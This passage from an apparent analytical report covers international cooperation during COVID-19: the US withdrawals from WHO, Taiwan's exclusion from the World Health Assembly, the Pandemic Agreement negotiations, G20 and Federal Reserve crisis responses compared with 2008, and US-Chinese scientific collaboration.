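The Independent Panel thought WHO had declared the emergency about eight days late, and partly blamed the Regulations. It proposed giving WHO the right to publish information about outbreaks without a government's approval and to send experts to a site at short notice. It also proposed limiting Directors-General to a single seven-year term, so that they would not need governments' votes for re-election. Governments have since agreed to pay higher dues, as the Panel also proposed, but they have not given WHO the right to enter outbreak sites.

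### The first withdrawal, 2020–2021

Trump halted American funding for WHO on 14 April 2020 while his administration reviewed the organization's conduct. On 18 May, the day the World Health Assembly opened, he sent Tedros a letter demanding "major substantive improvements" within 30 days. He threatened to make the freeze permanent and reconsider American membership if WHO did not comply. He also accused WHO of ignoring December 2019 reports about the virus in the medical journal The Lancet. The Lancet replied that it had published nothing on the outbreak until 24 January 2020.

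On 29 May, 11 days after the letter and before his own deadline had passed, Trump said that the United States was ending its relationship with WHO. His administration formally notified the UN Secretary-General of the withdrawal on 6 July.

The notice could not take effect for a year. WHO's Constitution has no withdrawal clause, an omission that Steven Solomon, the agency's principal legal officer, called "very deliberate" in NPR's *The U.S. says its divorce from WHO is final on Jan. 22* (2026). But when Congress approved American membership in 1948, it reserved a right to leave, which no other country has. To use that right, the United States was required to give a year's notice and pay in full what it owed for WHO's current fiscal year.

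The one-year notice period extended beyond the presidential election, and Joe Biden cancelled the withdrawal on 20 January 2021, his first day in office. The United States was still a member, so it did not need to rejoin. In February Biden's administration said it would pay more than $200 million in overdue and current dues.

### The second withdrawal, 2025–2026

Trump started the withdrawal earlier in his second term than in his first. He signed an order to leave WHO on 20 January 2025, hours after his inauguration, and the government gave formal notice two days later, according to Just Security, an American legal website. This time the notice period ended three years before the next inauguration. The government stopped its payments, recalled its staff from WHO's offices and left the agency's committees and working groups. On 22 January 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services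 (HHS) announced in *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* that the exit was complete.

Washington had met the first of the 1948 conditions but not the second, which required it to pay its dues. WHO puts the unpaid dues for 2024 and 2025 at $260.6 million, according to Health Policy Watch, while NPR gives $278 million and Just Security at least $133 million. The totals probably differ because WHO bills its larger members half in dollars and half in Swiss francs. Just Security counts about $65 million for each year, half of the American dues, and a stronger franc would raise the full total above $260.6 million, which could explain NPR's figure.

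The State Department told NPR that it would pay nothing before leaving, because WHO's failures had already cost Americans too much. The administration also denied that the 1948 terms require payment, although their text does. Lawrence Gostin, a professor of global health law who directs a WHO-affiliated centre, called the departure "unlawful" but saw nobody who could stop it, since there was no lawsuit and Congress was not acting. Brett Schaefer of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research organisation, replied that a sovereign country is entitled to leave. Both can be right, because a government can stop taking part whenever it likes and still owe the money.

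Other governments have avoided ruling on the American withdrawal. When WHO's 34-member executive board met in February 2026, Israel was the only member to speak about the withdrawal, which it supported, according to TAG24's *World Health Organization to decide on US withdrawal in May*. China's representative, attending without a seat on the board, said that members "cannot enter or exit at their will". In May, Health Policy Watch reported that the Assembly was about to suspend American voting rights, a penalty that applies only to members, over unpaid dues.

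The Assembly also discussed Argentina, which announced its departure in 2025 and has no reserved right to leave. InfoSanPedro's *La OMS se dio por notificada de la salida de la Argentina* reports that delegates deleted a line saying Argentina's withdrawal had taken effect and only noted its letter. WHO took a similar approach when the Soviet Union and its allies walked out in 1949 and 1950. It listed them as inactive members and, when they returned a few years later, asked for only a token payment for the years they had missed. Leaving the American exit unrecognised would make it just as easy for a future president to bring the United States back.

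### Washington's reasons and the replies

HHS accuses WHO of delaying its emergency declaration and its use of the word "pandemic", and says this lost "critical weeks". WHO replies that it had alerted governments before China reported the first death on 11 January 2020, and that it declared the emergency when there were few known cases outside China. The Independent Panel's estimate of eight days is a better measure of WHO's delay than HHS's "weeks". An earlier declaration might also have changed little, since few governments acted on the actual one.

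HHS is right that WHO praised China despite signs of suppressed information, and that it was slow to accept that the virus spread through the air. On 28 March 2020 WHO posted on social media that COVID-19 was "NOT airborne", and it took more than a year to say clearly that infectious particles could linger and travel in badly ventilated rooms. This was one of WHO's worst scientific errors, but it had little to do with deference to China.

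The weakest charge against WHO appears in a joint statement published by HHS, in which Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. blame it for small businesses "devastated by WHO-driven restrictions". WHO says it never recommended lockdowns or mandates for masks or vaccines. It did praise China's lockdowns, which may have encouraged lockdowns elsewhere, but state governors and mayors ordered the American ones.

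In his 2025 order, Trump also complained that China, with a far larger population, contributed nearly 90% less than the United States. That is about right for total payments in 2022 and 2023, when the United States gave $1.284 billion, according to Health Policy Watch, and China gave about $157 million. But mandatory dues made up only $218 million of the American total and $115 million of the Chinese total. The rest was voluntary, so Washington could have cut its payments by more than 80% without leaving WHO or breaking any rule.

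### The effect on WHO's work

The United States had paid WHO an average of $111 million a year in dues and about $570 million a year in voluntary contributions, according to HHS. WHO probably lost less than that, because American giving had fallen since the height of the pandemic. It had expected $750.9 million from the United States for 2024 and 2025 together, or about $375 million a year.

The lost American funding was still too much to replace. In May 2025 the Assembly approved a core budget of $4.2 billion for 2026 and 2027, down from the $5.3 billion first proposed, and raised every member's dues by 20%. Several European governments were also cutting aid, so the American withdrawal was not the only cause of the reduction. In November 2025 WHO forecast that it would lose 2,371 of its 9,401 posts by the middle of 2026. Particle.news' *WHO Board Weighs U.S. Withdrawal as Agency Seeks $1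 Billion* later reported 1,241 layoffs and 1,162 other departures, a similar total of 2,403.

The withdrawal weakened disease surveillance, though this damage is harder to measure. The United States had alone funded a WHO network of more than 700 laboratories that test for measles and rubella, at a cost of about $8 million a year. Tedros warned in March 2025 that the network might have to shut down. American scientists also lost their seats on the committees where specialists share information about new outbreaks, often before it is published.

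The American government says it will get the same information through direct agreements with other countries. That may work with governments that want American aid. China and Russia are much less likely to sign, and Washington complained in 2020 that it had not received early warnings from China. Even Washington's request to Russia in October 2026 over the death in Siberia relied on the International Health Regulations, which WHO administers.

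### What China pledged and paid

China gave WHO $50 million in March and April 2020. On 18 May, the day of Trump's ultimatum, Xi told the Assembly that China would provide $2 billion over two years to help countries affected by the pandemic, especially developing ones. He did not promise WHO any particular share, though many people took the pledge as a gift to the agency. Beijing has published too little about the spending for outsiders to trace it.

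In May 2025, as the United States was leaving the World Health Organization (WHO), a Chinese vice-premier promised the organization $500 million over five years. Even if China pays all of it on top of its dues, $100 million a year would replace about a quarter of what WHO had expected from the United States in 2024 and 2025. The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026) reports that China now pays the most in dues but that its voluntary donations stayed low in 2025.

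China became more important to WHO although its voluntary contributions rose little. Its dues rose because the UN formula follows national income, and it became the largest payer of dues because the United States stopped paying. If American officials wanted to reduce Beijing's influence over the agency, leaving was an odd choice. Their strongest defense is that years of membership and generous funding had not reduced it either.

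### Taiwan's lost seat

The government of the Republic of China moved to Taiwan in 1949 after losing the civil war to the Communists, but it kept China's UN seat until 1971. That year the General Assembly adopted Resolution 2758, which recognised the People's Republic as China's only legitimate representative and expelled "the representatives of Chiang Kai-shek", Taiwan's leader at the time. The World Health Assembly did the same at WHO in 1972. Neither resolution mentions Taiwan by name, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ally proposal fails, keeping Taiwan out of WHA*. Beijing says the resolutions establish that it represents Taiwan, while Taiwan and its allies say they only decided who represents China.

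Taiwan attended the World Health Assembly as an observer every year from 2009 to 2016, under the name "Chinese Taipei". Its president for most of that time, Ma Ying-jeou, accepted a vague formula that there is one China. His successor, Tsai Ing-wen of the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), did not, and the invitations stopped after 2016.

Taiwan's attendance depended on Beijing's consent, not on the resolutions, which were the same in all those years. China's foreign ministry comes close to admitting this in Global Times' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the 79th WHA’s Rejection of the Proposal* (2026), where a spokesperson blames the DPP's "separatist stance" for removing the political basis for Taiwan's attendance.

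### The email of 31 December 2019

On the day of the first reports, Taiwan emailed WHO about at least seven cases of "atypical pneumonia". It said that the Wuhan authorities did not believe the illness was SARS and that "cases have been isolated for treatment", and it asked for any relevant information.

Taiwan published the text in April 2020 and called it a warning. Its officials argued that Chinese speakers commonly use "atypical pneumonia" to mean SARS, and that doctors isolate patients when they fear a disease is contagious. They said any public health professional should have understood what the text meant. American officials repeated the claim that WHO had ignored a Taiwanese warning about human-to-human transmission.

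WHO answered that the email did not mention human-to-human transmission and was a request for information, like those it received from others. WHO has the better case on the wording. Hospitals also isolate patients with unexplained pneumonia as a precaution, and the email contained no evidence that WHO's staff did not already have that day.

WHO's handling of the email is a better ground for complaint. Taiwan says WHO acknowledged the message but never sent the information Taiwan had asked for. Any member state would have had a right to expect more than an acknowledgment.

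### Masks and the 2020 Assembly

Taiwan used mask donations to argue for a place at WHO. It had banned mask exports on 24 January 2020, earlier than most governments. The state bought the entire output of local factories, and soldiers helped on the production lines. Daily output rose from about 2 million masks to more than 15 million by May. On 1 April Tsai promised 10 million masks to other countries, including 7 million to Europe and 2 million to the United States. By late 2020 Taiwan had donated about 51 million masks to more than 80 countries under the slogan "Taiwan can help".

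That was close to the 53 million masks that China's government said it had donated by early May, though Taiwan had only about one-sixtieth of China's population. The export ban helped make the gifts possible, because the government controlled every mask made in Taiwan and could decide which foreigners got them. Taiwan did not let firms export freely again until June.

Meanwhile, Taiwan's relations with WHO were getting worse. On 8 April Tedros said that he had received racist abuse and death threats for months, that the campaign came from Taiwan, and that its foreign ministry knew about it. The ministry denied any part in it and demanded an apology.

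Taiwan's allies, with American support, asked the May Assembly to invite it as an observer. WHO's lawyers said that the Director-General could invite Taiwan only if member states clearly supported it, and they were divided. On the opening day, Taiwan agreed to postpone the question so that a shortened online session could deal with the pandemic. When the Assembly resumed in November, it declined to put the proposal on its agenda. Ursula von der Leyen had publicly thanked Taiwan for its masks in April, but most governments had more at stake in their relations with Beijing.

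### What exclusion cost

Taiwan protected itself in 2020 despite its exclusion from WHO, but the exclusion caused some damage. WHO counted Taiwan's cases under China's. When Italy stopped flights from China on 31 January, it also stopped flights from Taiwan, although Taiwan had only about ten cases. Taiwan's government says it applied to attend 187 WHO technical meetings between 2009 and 2019 and was admitted to 57.

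China's foreign ministry calls the claim that Taiwan's exclusion leaves a gap in global health "a politically-driven lie". It says that Taiwan can exchange information with WHO under the Regulations, and that Beijing approved 18 Taiwanese experts for WHO's technical activities in the past year. It does not say how many applied. In describing these approvals, the ministry also confirms Taiwan's main objection, that Beijing decides whether Taiwanese doctors may talk to WHO.

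Taiwan's exclusion could do much more harm in another outbreak. During SARS in 2003, WHO did not send experts to Taiwan until early May, about seven weeks after the island found its first cases, and Taiwan went on to have one of the worst outbreaks outside mainland China. By 2020, Taiwan had spent years preparing to manage an outbreak alone.

Taiwan's exclusion may have harmed other countries as well. Two Taiwanese doctors visited Wuhan in mid-January 2020, and on 16 January their government said publicly that limited spread between people could not be ruled out. Taiwan had no seat from which to press that point when WHO's Emergency Committee met six days later. The harm was probably small, because WHO had already raised the possibility of such spread.

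On 18 May 2026, the World Health Assembly rejected Taiwan's participation for the tenth year in a row. Palau and Paraguay spoke for the proposal to include Taiwan, China and Pakistan spoke against it, and the Assembly's president then left it off the agenda. Focus Taiwan does not mention a roll-call vote, so there is no count of how many members supported each side. The American withdrawal has weakened Taiwan's position, because its most powerful supporter no longer takes part in the meetings.

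### The Pandemic Agreement

In December 2021 WHO's members began to negotiate a treaty to address the problems of the pandemic, alongside changes to the International Health Regulations. The World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, after a committee vote of 124 to 0 with 11 abstentions. The United States took no part because Trump's January order had also ended its participation in the talks.

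WHO describes the Agreement as legally binding, but the Agreement leaves most decisions to governments and gives WHO no power to order lockdowns, travel bans or vaccinations. It calls for emergency trade limits to be targeted, proportionate, transparent and temporary. Many countries' bans on mask exports in March 2020 would have failed at least the transparency standard, but a government that failed it again would face no penalty.

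The most important promise concerns vaccines. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and manufacturers that join the system would reserve part of their output for WHO to distribute in a pandemic. The target is 20% of output as it is produced, with at least half of that donated and the rest sold at affordable prices. Countries would then benefit from sharing a new virus, which should make some of them more willing to report outbreaks despite the risk of border closures.

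Members left the details to an annex on "pathogen access and benefit sharing" (PABS). The Agreement needs 60 ratifications to take effect, and states cannot sign or ratify it until the annex is finished.

Both sides in the talks have in mind a dispute from 2007, when Indonesia stopped sending H5N1 bird flu samples to WHO. It had learned that an Australian company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesians might not be able to afford. WHO's members settled the dispute in 2011 with an influenza framework, under which companies that receive samples sign contracts to provide vaccines, medicines or other help in a pandemic.

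That bargain relies on control of physical samples. In January 2020, vaccine developers started work from a downloaded genetic sequence, without waiting for a sample from China. If anyone can download a sequence anonymously, WHO cannot know which companies owe it vaccines.

Developing countries therefore want users of the system to identify themselves and sign enforceable contracts. Richer countries, many of them home to drug companies, want to allow anonymous access, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. They have a serious argument that scientists work fastest when data are open and that a few days' delay at the start of a pandemic can lead to many deaths. But GISAID, one of the databases scientists used most during COVID-19, already made users register and accept conditions, and scientists still designed vaccines and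 tracked variants at record speed. Requiring registration therefore seems reasonable, though it is harder to agree on what a registered company must then provide.

Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline. They agreed to ask the Assembly to extend it to May 2027 or an earlier special session, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*. Meetings in July and September ended without consensus. In September, delegates discussed which pathogens the system should cover and which laboratories and databases should take part. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, describes the September talks as calm and slowly converging. He writes for Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries' interests, so his optimism is more credible than the usual official optimism. The negotiators scheduled another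 round for 2 to 13 November, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* gives May 2027 as the target.

The United States is building a rival system for sharing pathogen samples. Since late 2025 it has offered African governments health aid under bilateral agreements. Under drafts that journalists obtained, recipients would share samples and genetic sequences with Washington within days, with no guarantee of vaccines in return. Countries that agree to this have less to bargain with in the WHO negotiations in Geneva because they have already promised their samples to the United States.

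American companies could still sign contracts with WHO, because the system binds manufacturers whether or not their home country has joined the Agreement. But a contract is of little use if the government of the country where the doses are made blocks their export, as India did to COVAX in 2021. The Agreement's rule on trade measures would apply only to countries that ratify it, and they could ignore it without penalty.

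On 12 October 2026 the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration on pandemics by 153 votes to 3. The United States, Israel and Argentina voted against it in a dispute over vaccine access and sharing, according to Arete News' *U.N. adopts pandemic declaration as global health divisions deepen* (2026). The declaration is not binding, as The Rio Times' *Argentina Among 3 to Reject UN Pandemic Declaration* (2026) notes, so supporting it committed the other 153 governments to very little. They have not yet agreed on the annex, which would require them to hand over samples and doses.

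## The G7, G20 and Security Council in 2020 compared with the 2008 financial crisis

The leaders of the largest economies control national budgets and trade policy, which WHO does not, and they had tried to coordinate both after the financial crisis of 2008. That crisis started with bad mortgage loans in the United States and became a worldwide recession after the American investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. The G20's leaders met two months later, and in April 2009 they announced $1.1 trillion of support for the world economy. They announced no comparable joint package in 2020. The two responses differed less than the announcements did, because much of the $1.1 trillion was not new, and in both crises most of the support came from central banks and national budgets.

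### The summits of 2008 and 2009

The G20 was a forum for finance ministers and central bank governors until President George W. Bush invited its members' leaders to a summit in Washington on 15 November 2008. The G20's *Declaration of the Summit on Financial Markets and the World Economy* (2008) blamed investors who had chased high returns without weighing the risks, and regulators in some advanced countries who had let those risks build up. It was widely understood to mean mainly the United States, though it did not name the country, and Bush accepted it. The leaders also promised to introduce no new trade barriers or export restrictions for 12 months.

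They met again in London on 2 April 2009, hosted by the British prime minister, Gordon Brown. The G20's *The Global Plan for Recovery and Reform* (2009) extended the trade promise to the end of 2010 and announced the $1.1 trillion. Most of it was for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments that run short of foreign currency. In *Numbers mask lack of specifics*, an analysis for the Financial Times, Chris Giles looked at where the money would come from.

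| Part of the London package | Headline figure | What Giles found |
|---|---|---|
| Loans from governments to the IMF | $500 billion | Japan and the EU had already pledged about $200 billion; the rest was a general promise |
| New IMF reserve assets | $250 billion | New money, but 44% would go to the G7 countries |
| Trade finance | $250 billion | $3–4 billion of new money; the rest was a target for the amount of trade financed |
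| Lending by development banks | $100 billion | Mostly money the banks would borrow on the markets, some of it brought forward |

Giles concluded that new commitments came to less than $100 billion. That total must leave out the $250 billion in reserve assets, which he also describes as new. Amandla's *G20's trillion dollar magic tricks* (2009), which reprints an analysis by the campaigning Bretton Woods Project, gives a somewhat higher estimate, with less than half of the $1.1 trillion being new or guaranteed money.

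Some of the vaguer promises also led to funding later. Giles found no new Chinese commitment in April 2009, while Inter Press Service listed $40 billion from China. The IMF issued the reserve assets in August, and in September China agreed to buy up to about $50 billion of IMF notes.

The London statement also claimed that governments would provide $5 trillion of stimulus by the end of 2010. According to Giles, the British Treasury said this was the total rise in G20 government borrowing from 2008 to 2010, and nobody had promised anything extra in London. Part of the rise was automatic, because tax receipts fall and unemployment payments grow in any recession. American and British officials had argued before the summit that only deliberate measures should count, and continental Europeans disagreed. Brookings' *The April 2009 London G-20 Summit in Retrospect* (2010) calls this a false debate,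 since both support demand. They do, but governments would have paid the unemployed without a summit, so the $5 trillion is poor evidence of cooperation.

The political scientist Daniel Drezner recounts in *The Irony of Global Economic Governance* (2012) that 17 of the G20's 20 members had broken the trade promise within six months of the crisis, with a total of 47 measures. But protectionist measures affected less than 0.8% of world trade in the first year after the worst of the crisis, and only 0.2% in 2010.

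China helped in these years by announcing its own stimulus of 4 trillion yuan (about $586 billion) in November 2008 and continuing to buy American government debt. In Good Authority's interview *The G20 didn't help much during the financial crisis* (2015), the political economist Eric Helleiner attributes China's help partly to its dependence on the dollar and on American customers. Chinese leaders also appreciated American support for giving them a larger say in international financial bodies.

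### The video summit of March 2020

King Salman of Saudi Arabia chaired the G20 leaders' video call on 26 March 2020. *G20 leaders to inject $5 trillion into global economy* (2020), a Reuters report in Dawn, described the leaders as more united than at any time since the financial crisis. In its statement, the G20 (2020) promised to share data, expand production of medical supplies and strengthen WHO's mandate. Nineteen days later, Trump said he would halt American funding for WHO.

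The leaders also said in the statement that they were "injecting over $5 trillion into the global economy". As in 2009, this figure was mostly the sum of what governments were doing at home. It included loan guarantees, which cost a government nothing unless the borrower fails to pay. If the leaders counted the package of about $2 trillion that the US Senate had passed the night before, it made up about two-fifths of the total.

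National stimulus worked without much coordination. A government that supports its own workers and firms in a slump gets most of the benefit itself, so it has a reason to act whatever its neighbours do. Its neighbours also gain because some of the money is spent on imports. Poorer governments had the same reason to spend but could not borrow as cheaply.

In March 2020, dozens of governments were restricting exports of medical goods, but G20 leaders reached no real agreement on medical supplies and did not ask any government to lift its restrictions. They said that emergency measures would be "targeted, proportionate, transparent, and temporary", the same standard that the Pandemic Agreement set out five years later. They also promised to keep vital supplies moving "consistent with the needs of our citizens", which a government that had banned mask exports could claim it was already doing.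 In 2008, G20 leaders had explicitly promised not to impose new export restrictions.

### Debt payments and IMF reserve assets

The G20's main joint measure in 2020 was to let poor countries postpone debt payments. Its finance ministers agreed to this on 15 April, the day after Trump's announcement about WHO, and both the United States and China took part. Of the 73 eligible countries, 48 joined, and they postponed an estimated $12.9 billion in payments between May 2020 and December 2021, according to the World Bank (2022). The Paris Club, a group of mostly Western creditor governments, deferred $4.6 billion of this. China was the largest lender outside the club, so it probably deferred much of the rest.

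The countries still owed the money. They had six years to repay what they postponed in 2021, with no payments due in the first year. Postponement helped governments that needed cash for hospitals immediately, but not those that had borrowed too much.

The scheme also suspended much less debt than the G20 had promised, which was more than $20 billion in 2020 alone. *How the G20 debt suspension initiative benefits private lenders* (2021), a briefing by the campaign group Debt Justice, examined 46 countries that applied. Up to June 2021, they postponed $10.3 billion in payments, had $0.6 billion cancelled and paid $36.4 billion, so they got relief on 23% of what was due.

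Most of the shortfall came from creditors who stayed out. The G20 called on banks and investment funds to join but did not require them to, and only one private creditor joined. Private lenders collected $14.9 billion from the 46 countries and suspended 0.2% of their payments. Oxfam's *Passing The Buck On Debt Relief* (2020) points out that the G20 did not oblige development banks such as the World Bank to take part either. Creditors that kept collecting benefited when others suspended payments, because the debtor countries then had more cash to pay them.

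The IMF could have provided much more by issuing special drawing rights (SDRs), a reserve asset, as it had in 2009. The IMF distributes SDRs in proportion to each member's quota, which roughly follows the size of its economy, and governments can exchange them for dollars or euros. In April 2020 France and others wanted an issue of about $500 billion. Bloomberg's *France Says U.S. Is Opposed to Increasing IMF Crisis Powers* (2020) explains that this needed 85% of the IMF's votes. The United States blocked the issue, which it could do alone because it has more than 15% of the votes.

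Steven Mnuchin, the US treasury secretary, objected that 70% of the new IMF reserve assets would go to G20 countries, most of which did not need them, and only 3% to low-income countries. He wanted rich countries to contribute to the IMF's funds for the poorest instead. American officials also disliked giving reserves to Iran and China, according to The Business Standard's *US stalling massive IMF liquidity boost over Iran, China*.

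Mnuchin's percentages were about right, but they did not support his conclusion. Three per cent of $500 billion is $15 billion, which is more than the debt scheme postponed in 20 months. Poor countries would not have had to repay that money and would have owed only interest on the SDRs they used. The SDRs that Germany left unused would not have cost them anything.

The United States changed its position on issuing special drawing rights, the IMF's reserve asset, in March 2021, two months after Joe Biden took office. The IMF's governors approved an issue worth $650 billion on 2 August, and it took effect on 23 August. About $275 billion went to emerging and developing countries, according to the IMF (2021). Poor countries had waited 16 months since the American refusal, whereas in 2009 the same step took less than five months from the leaders' agreement.

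### "Wuhan virus" and the ceasefire resolution

The G7 foreign ministers met by video on 25 March 2020, the day before the G20 leaders met. The United States chaired the G7 that year. BuzzFeed News saw an American draft statement that called the disease the "Wuhan Virus" throughout and noted that, by China's own account, the outbreak had begun there. The other ministers rejected the name, which WHO had avoided because it stigmatised a place. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo insisted on keeping it, so the ministers issued no joint statement.

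The G7 foreign ministers did agree on priorities, which their governments described separately. Global Affairs Canada's *Readout* (2020), for example, says that they stressed strengthening the response of the UN and WHO. The Associated Press reported that the G7's finance ministers had agreed the day before on a joint statement that used the name "COVID-19". The quarrel over the name therefore probably delayed little practical help, but Washington's failure to agree with its closest allies on how to describe the emergency gave Beijing an easy example of American isolation.

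In the Security Council, the dispute was between Washington and Beijing. On 23 March, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a worldwide ceasefire so that aid workers could reach people in war zones. France and Tunisia drafted a resolution supporting his call. *Months Later, U.N. Security Council Backs Call For Coronavirus Truce* (Nichols, 2020) reports that China wanted the resolution to back WHO, while the United States did not want WHO mentioned.

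The Council adopted Resolution 2532 unanimously on 1 July, 100 days after Guterres's appeal. The resolution, which did not name WHO, called on the parties to armed conflicts to stop fighting for at least 90 days, with an exception for operations against groups such as Islamic State. *UN Security Council's COVID-19 resolution* (Rome Reports, 2020) quotes Guterres as saying that the early gains from his appeal had expired by then. Colombia's ELN guerrillas, for instance, had stopped fighting in April and then resumed.

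A quick resolution probably would not have prolonged the ELN's truce, since the Council had no plan to enforce or reward one. But the delay wasted the weeks when armed groups were most willing to listen, and the only thing either government could gain from it was having one organisation named in the resolution or left out.

### Dollars from the Federal Reserve

While foreign ministers argued over wording, the US Federal Reserve lent hundreds of billions of dollars abroad. Many foreign banks and companies borrow in dollars, and in March 2020, as in 2008, frightened lenders stopped renewing these loans. Borrowers everywhere tried to get dollars at once.

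The Federal Reserve responded with swap lines. In a swap, a foreign central bank exchanges its own currency for dollars, which it lends to banks in its country. On an agreed date it returns the dollars with interest and gets its own currency back at the original exchange rate. If a Korean bank fails to repay, the Bank of Korea takes the loss. Because the exchange rate is set in advance, the Federal Reserve loses nothing if the won falls.

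The Federal Reserve already had standing swap lines with the central banks of Canada, Britain, Japan, Switzerland and the eurozone. On 15 March 2020 it made them cheaper to use, and four days later it added lines for nine more countries, with limits of $30 billion or $60 billion each. The 14 partners were the same as in 2008. Lending through the lines peaked at about $449 billion in late May, compared with $583 billion in December 2008. The Dallas Fed's *Swap lines curbed global dollar shortages, appreciation during COVID-19 crisis* (2024) credits the lines with easing the dollar shortage, and Choi, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) present evidence that they reduced strains in dollar markets. The size of the effect is uncertain because the Federal Reserve was taking many other measures at the same time.

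Other international lenders were slower. By the end of July 2020 the IMF and regional funds had committed about $90 billion, or 12.6% of what they could lend, according to research described by Cambridge Judge Business School.

Central bankers could move quickly because they did not need anyone's permission. According to a Congressional Research Service briefing (2020), the Federal Reserve set up the swaps under its ordinary rather than emergency powers. Trump often attacked its chairman, Jerome Powell, but had no vote on the swaps. The central banks also still had contracts and working relationships from the 2008 crisis, and they did not have to agree on a public statement about what had caused the new one.

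The swaps also served American interests. When foreign banks cannot borrow dollars, they get them by selling American assets, which pushes down the prices of those assets. The Federal Reserve can create as many dollars as it needs, so lending them to Japan did not leave fewer for American banks.

These advantages applied only to countries that the Federal Reserve chose, and it gave no swap lines to poor countries or China. In late March it opened a second facility that let many more central banks temporarily exchange American government bonds for dollars, but only countries that owned such bonds could use it. The swap lines are good evidence that financial partners still cooperated in 2020, but they provide little evidence about cooperation between rivals.

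### How much did the G20 do in 2009?

The Federal Reserve's large role in both crises suggests that international cooperation in 2009 may have a better reputation than it deserves. Helleiner (2016) takes this view in *Legacies of 2008*. He argues that American emergency lending was the most important international measure of the financial crisis, and that the Federal Reserve had set up all its swap lines before the first G20 leaders' summit. He calls this central bank cooperation "often neglected".

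Drezner defends the wider system by pointing to the economic recovery after 2008. World industrial output was 10% above its pre-crisis level four years after the crisis began, whereas it was still a third below its earlier level four years after the crash of 1929. Trade had recovered too, and governments had not returned to the tariff wars of the 1930s. But the recovery does not show how much the summits contributed, and Drezner gives much of the credit to central banks. The G20's agreement on stimulus also lasted little more than a year. At the Toronto summit in June 2010, the United States argued for more spending, but other members chose cuts.

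The London summit still achieved some things that leaders failed to achieve in 2020. It led the IMF to issue reserve assets within months and become a much larger lender. Leaders also made a specific promise on export restrictions, which let outsiders count the violations.

### Why 2020 went worse

Much of the difference comes from the kind of help countries needed. In 2009 they needed money, which central banks can create and governments can borrow, but in 2020 they also needed masks, which were scarce. Governments had been no better at sharing scarce goods in 2008, when some banned food exports. If the financial crisis had also caused a shortage of medical supplies, G20 members would probably have been much worse at keeping their promise to avoid new export restrictions.

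The United States supported an issue of the IMF's reserve assets in 2009, blocked an issue of the same assets in 2020 and supported one in 2021. Relations with China don't explain the last reversal, because they were about as bad in 2021 as in 2020, but the American administration had changed. Other governments could not lead in Washington's place because the United States had a veto. The Trump administration also chaired the G7 and used the group's draft statement to press the argument about Wuhan, whereas Bush had called the first G20 summit when American banks were at the centre of the crisis.

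Bush's willingness to accept some blame also helped. President Barack Obama said in London that admitting American regulatory failings had given him more influence there, according to PBS NewsHour's *G20 Pledges New IMF Aid, Passes on Stimulus Moves* (2009). Chinese leaders made no such admission about Wuhan in 2020.

Governments could help each other without agreeing on what caused the pandemic. Trump and Xi both endorsed the G20 statement of March 2020, which did not mention where the virus came from. The lack of an agreed cause mattered more for later reforms. After 2008, governments that blamed the crisis partly on weak regulation could set up the Financial Stability Board and tighten the rules for banks. China has never accepted that secrecy in Wuhan contributed to the pandemic, so it has had little reason to support stronger rights for WHO to investigate outbreaks.

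Bad relations between the United States and China damaged financial cooperation less than cooperation on WHO or the origin of the virus. In April 2020 the two governments joined the same scheme to postpone debt payments, while blocking each other's wording in the Security Council. Finance ministers could agree to postpone payments without saying who was to blame for the pandemic or whether WHO had handled it well.

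## Research collaboration between American and Chinese scientists

Scientists could work together without agreeing on who was to blame, and many did in early 2020. American and Chinese researchers co-wrote a larger share of the world's coronavirus papers than before the pandemic. But Chinese scientists could not freely share samples and records that their government controlled, and both governments have since made joint research harder.

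### The first public genome

On 3 January 2020, the virologist Zhang Yongzhen's laboratory in Shanghai received a sample from a patient in Wuhan. The Hindu describes the patient as a 41-year-old worker at the seafood market. The team had decoded the virus's genome by 5 January and told China's National Health Commission, according to a Radio France International report summarised by Chinascope. The commission had just forbidden laboratories to publish anything about the virus without permission.

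On 11 January Edward Holmes, a virologist at the University of Sydney who had long worked with Zhang, phoned him, got his consent to release the genome, and posted it on virological.org, an open discussion site. The post, *Novel 2019 coronavirus genome*, lists a Wuhan hospital and China's disease control agency among Zhang's partners. Chinese government laboratories released their own genome sequences the next day.

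Foreign researchers used the genomes within days. On 13 January WHO published a German team's instructions for a diagnostic test. The same day, the American company Moderna and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, finalized the design of a vaccine. They gave it to the first volunteer on 16 March.

Scientists could have had the genome of the new coronavirus two weeks earlier than they did. On 28 December 2019 Ren Lili, a scientist at a state institute in Beijing, submitted a nearly identical sequence to GenBank, a public database run by the US National Institutes of Health. GenBank's staff asked her for missing technical details, got no answer and never published it. The submission became known only in 2024, when a committee of the US Congress released documents about it.

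The authorities closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification" on 12 January. *Chinese laboratory that first shared coronavirus genome with world ordered to close*, in the South China Morning Post, cited a source at the laboratory who said that nobody had explained why and that the closure was holding up research. Zhang later denied that it had lasted long. In April 2024 he slept outside his laboratory for several days after his institute, citing safety renovations, shut it again. Neither closure was officially a punishment, but other Chinese scientists could easily have taken the first one as a warning.

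Zhang released the genome with Holmes, who worked in Australia, so the most useful scientific cooperation of the pandemic was between scientists in China and Australia rather than China and the United States. Americans benefited because Holmes had posted the genome publicly.

### Counting joint papers

Researchers usually measure collaboration by the addresses authors give on their papers. Under the common method of full counting, a paper with authors in the United States, Italy and China counts as one link for each pair of countries, however many authors each country has.

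*Consolidation in a crisis* (Fry, Cai and colleagues, 2020) compared 6,105 coronavirus papers from 2018 and 2019 with 4,327 from 1 January to 23 April 2020. Papers with authors in both the United States and China rose from 3.6% to 4.9% of the total, while the share with authors from more than one country fell from 42% to 31%. More than two-fifths of the later papers were preprints, which scientists post before peer review, and the earlier sample had none. The study still found an increase in the share of US-Chinese papers after adjusting for this difference.

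Part of the increase came from China's greater output. Chinese authors had contributed to 22% of the earlier papers and 39% of the later ones, so more papers would have had authors from both countries even if nobody had changed their habits. A standard correction takes the two countries' output into account:

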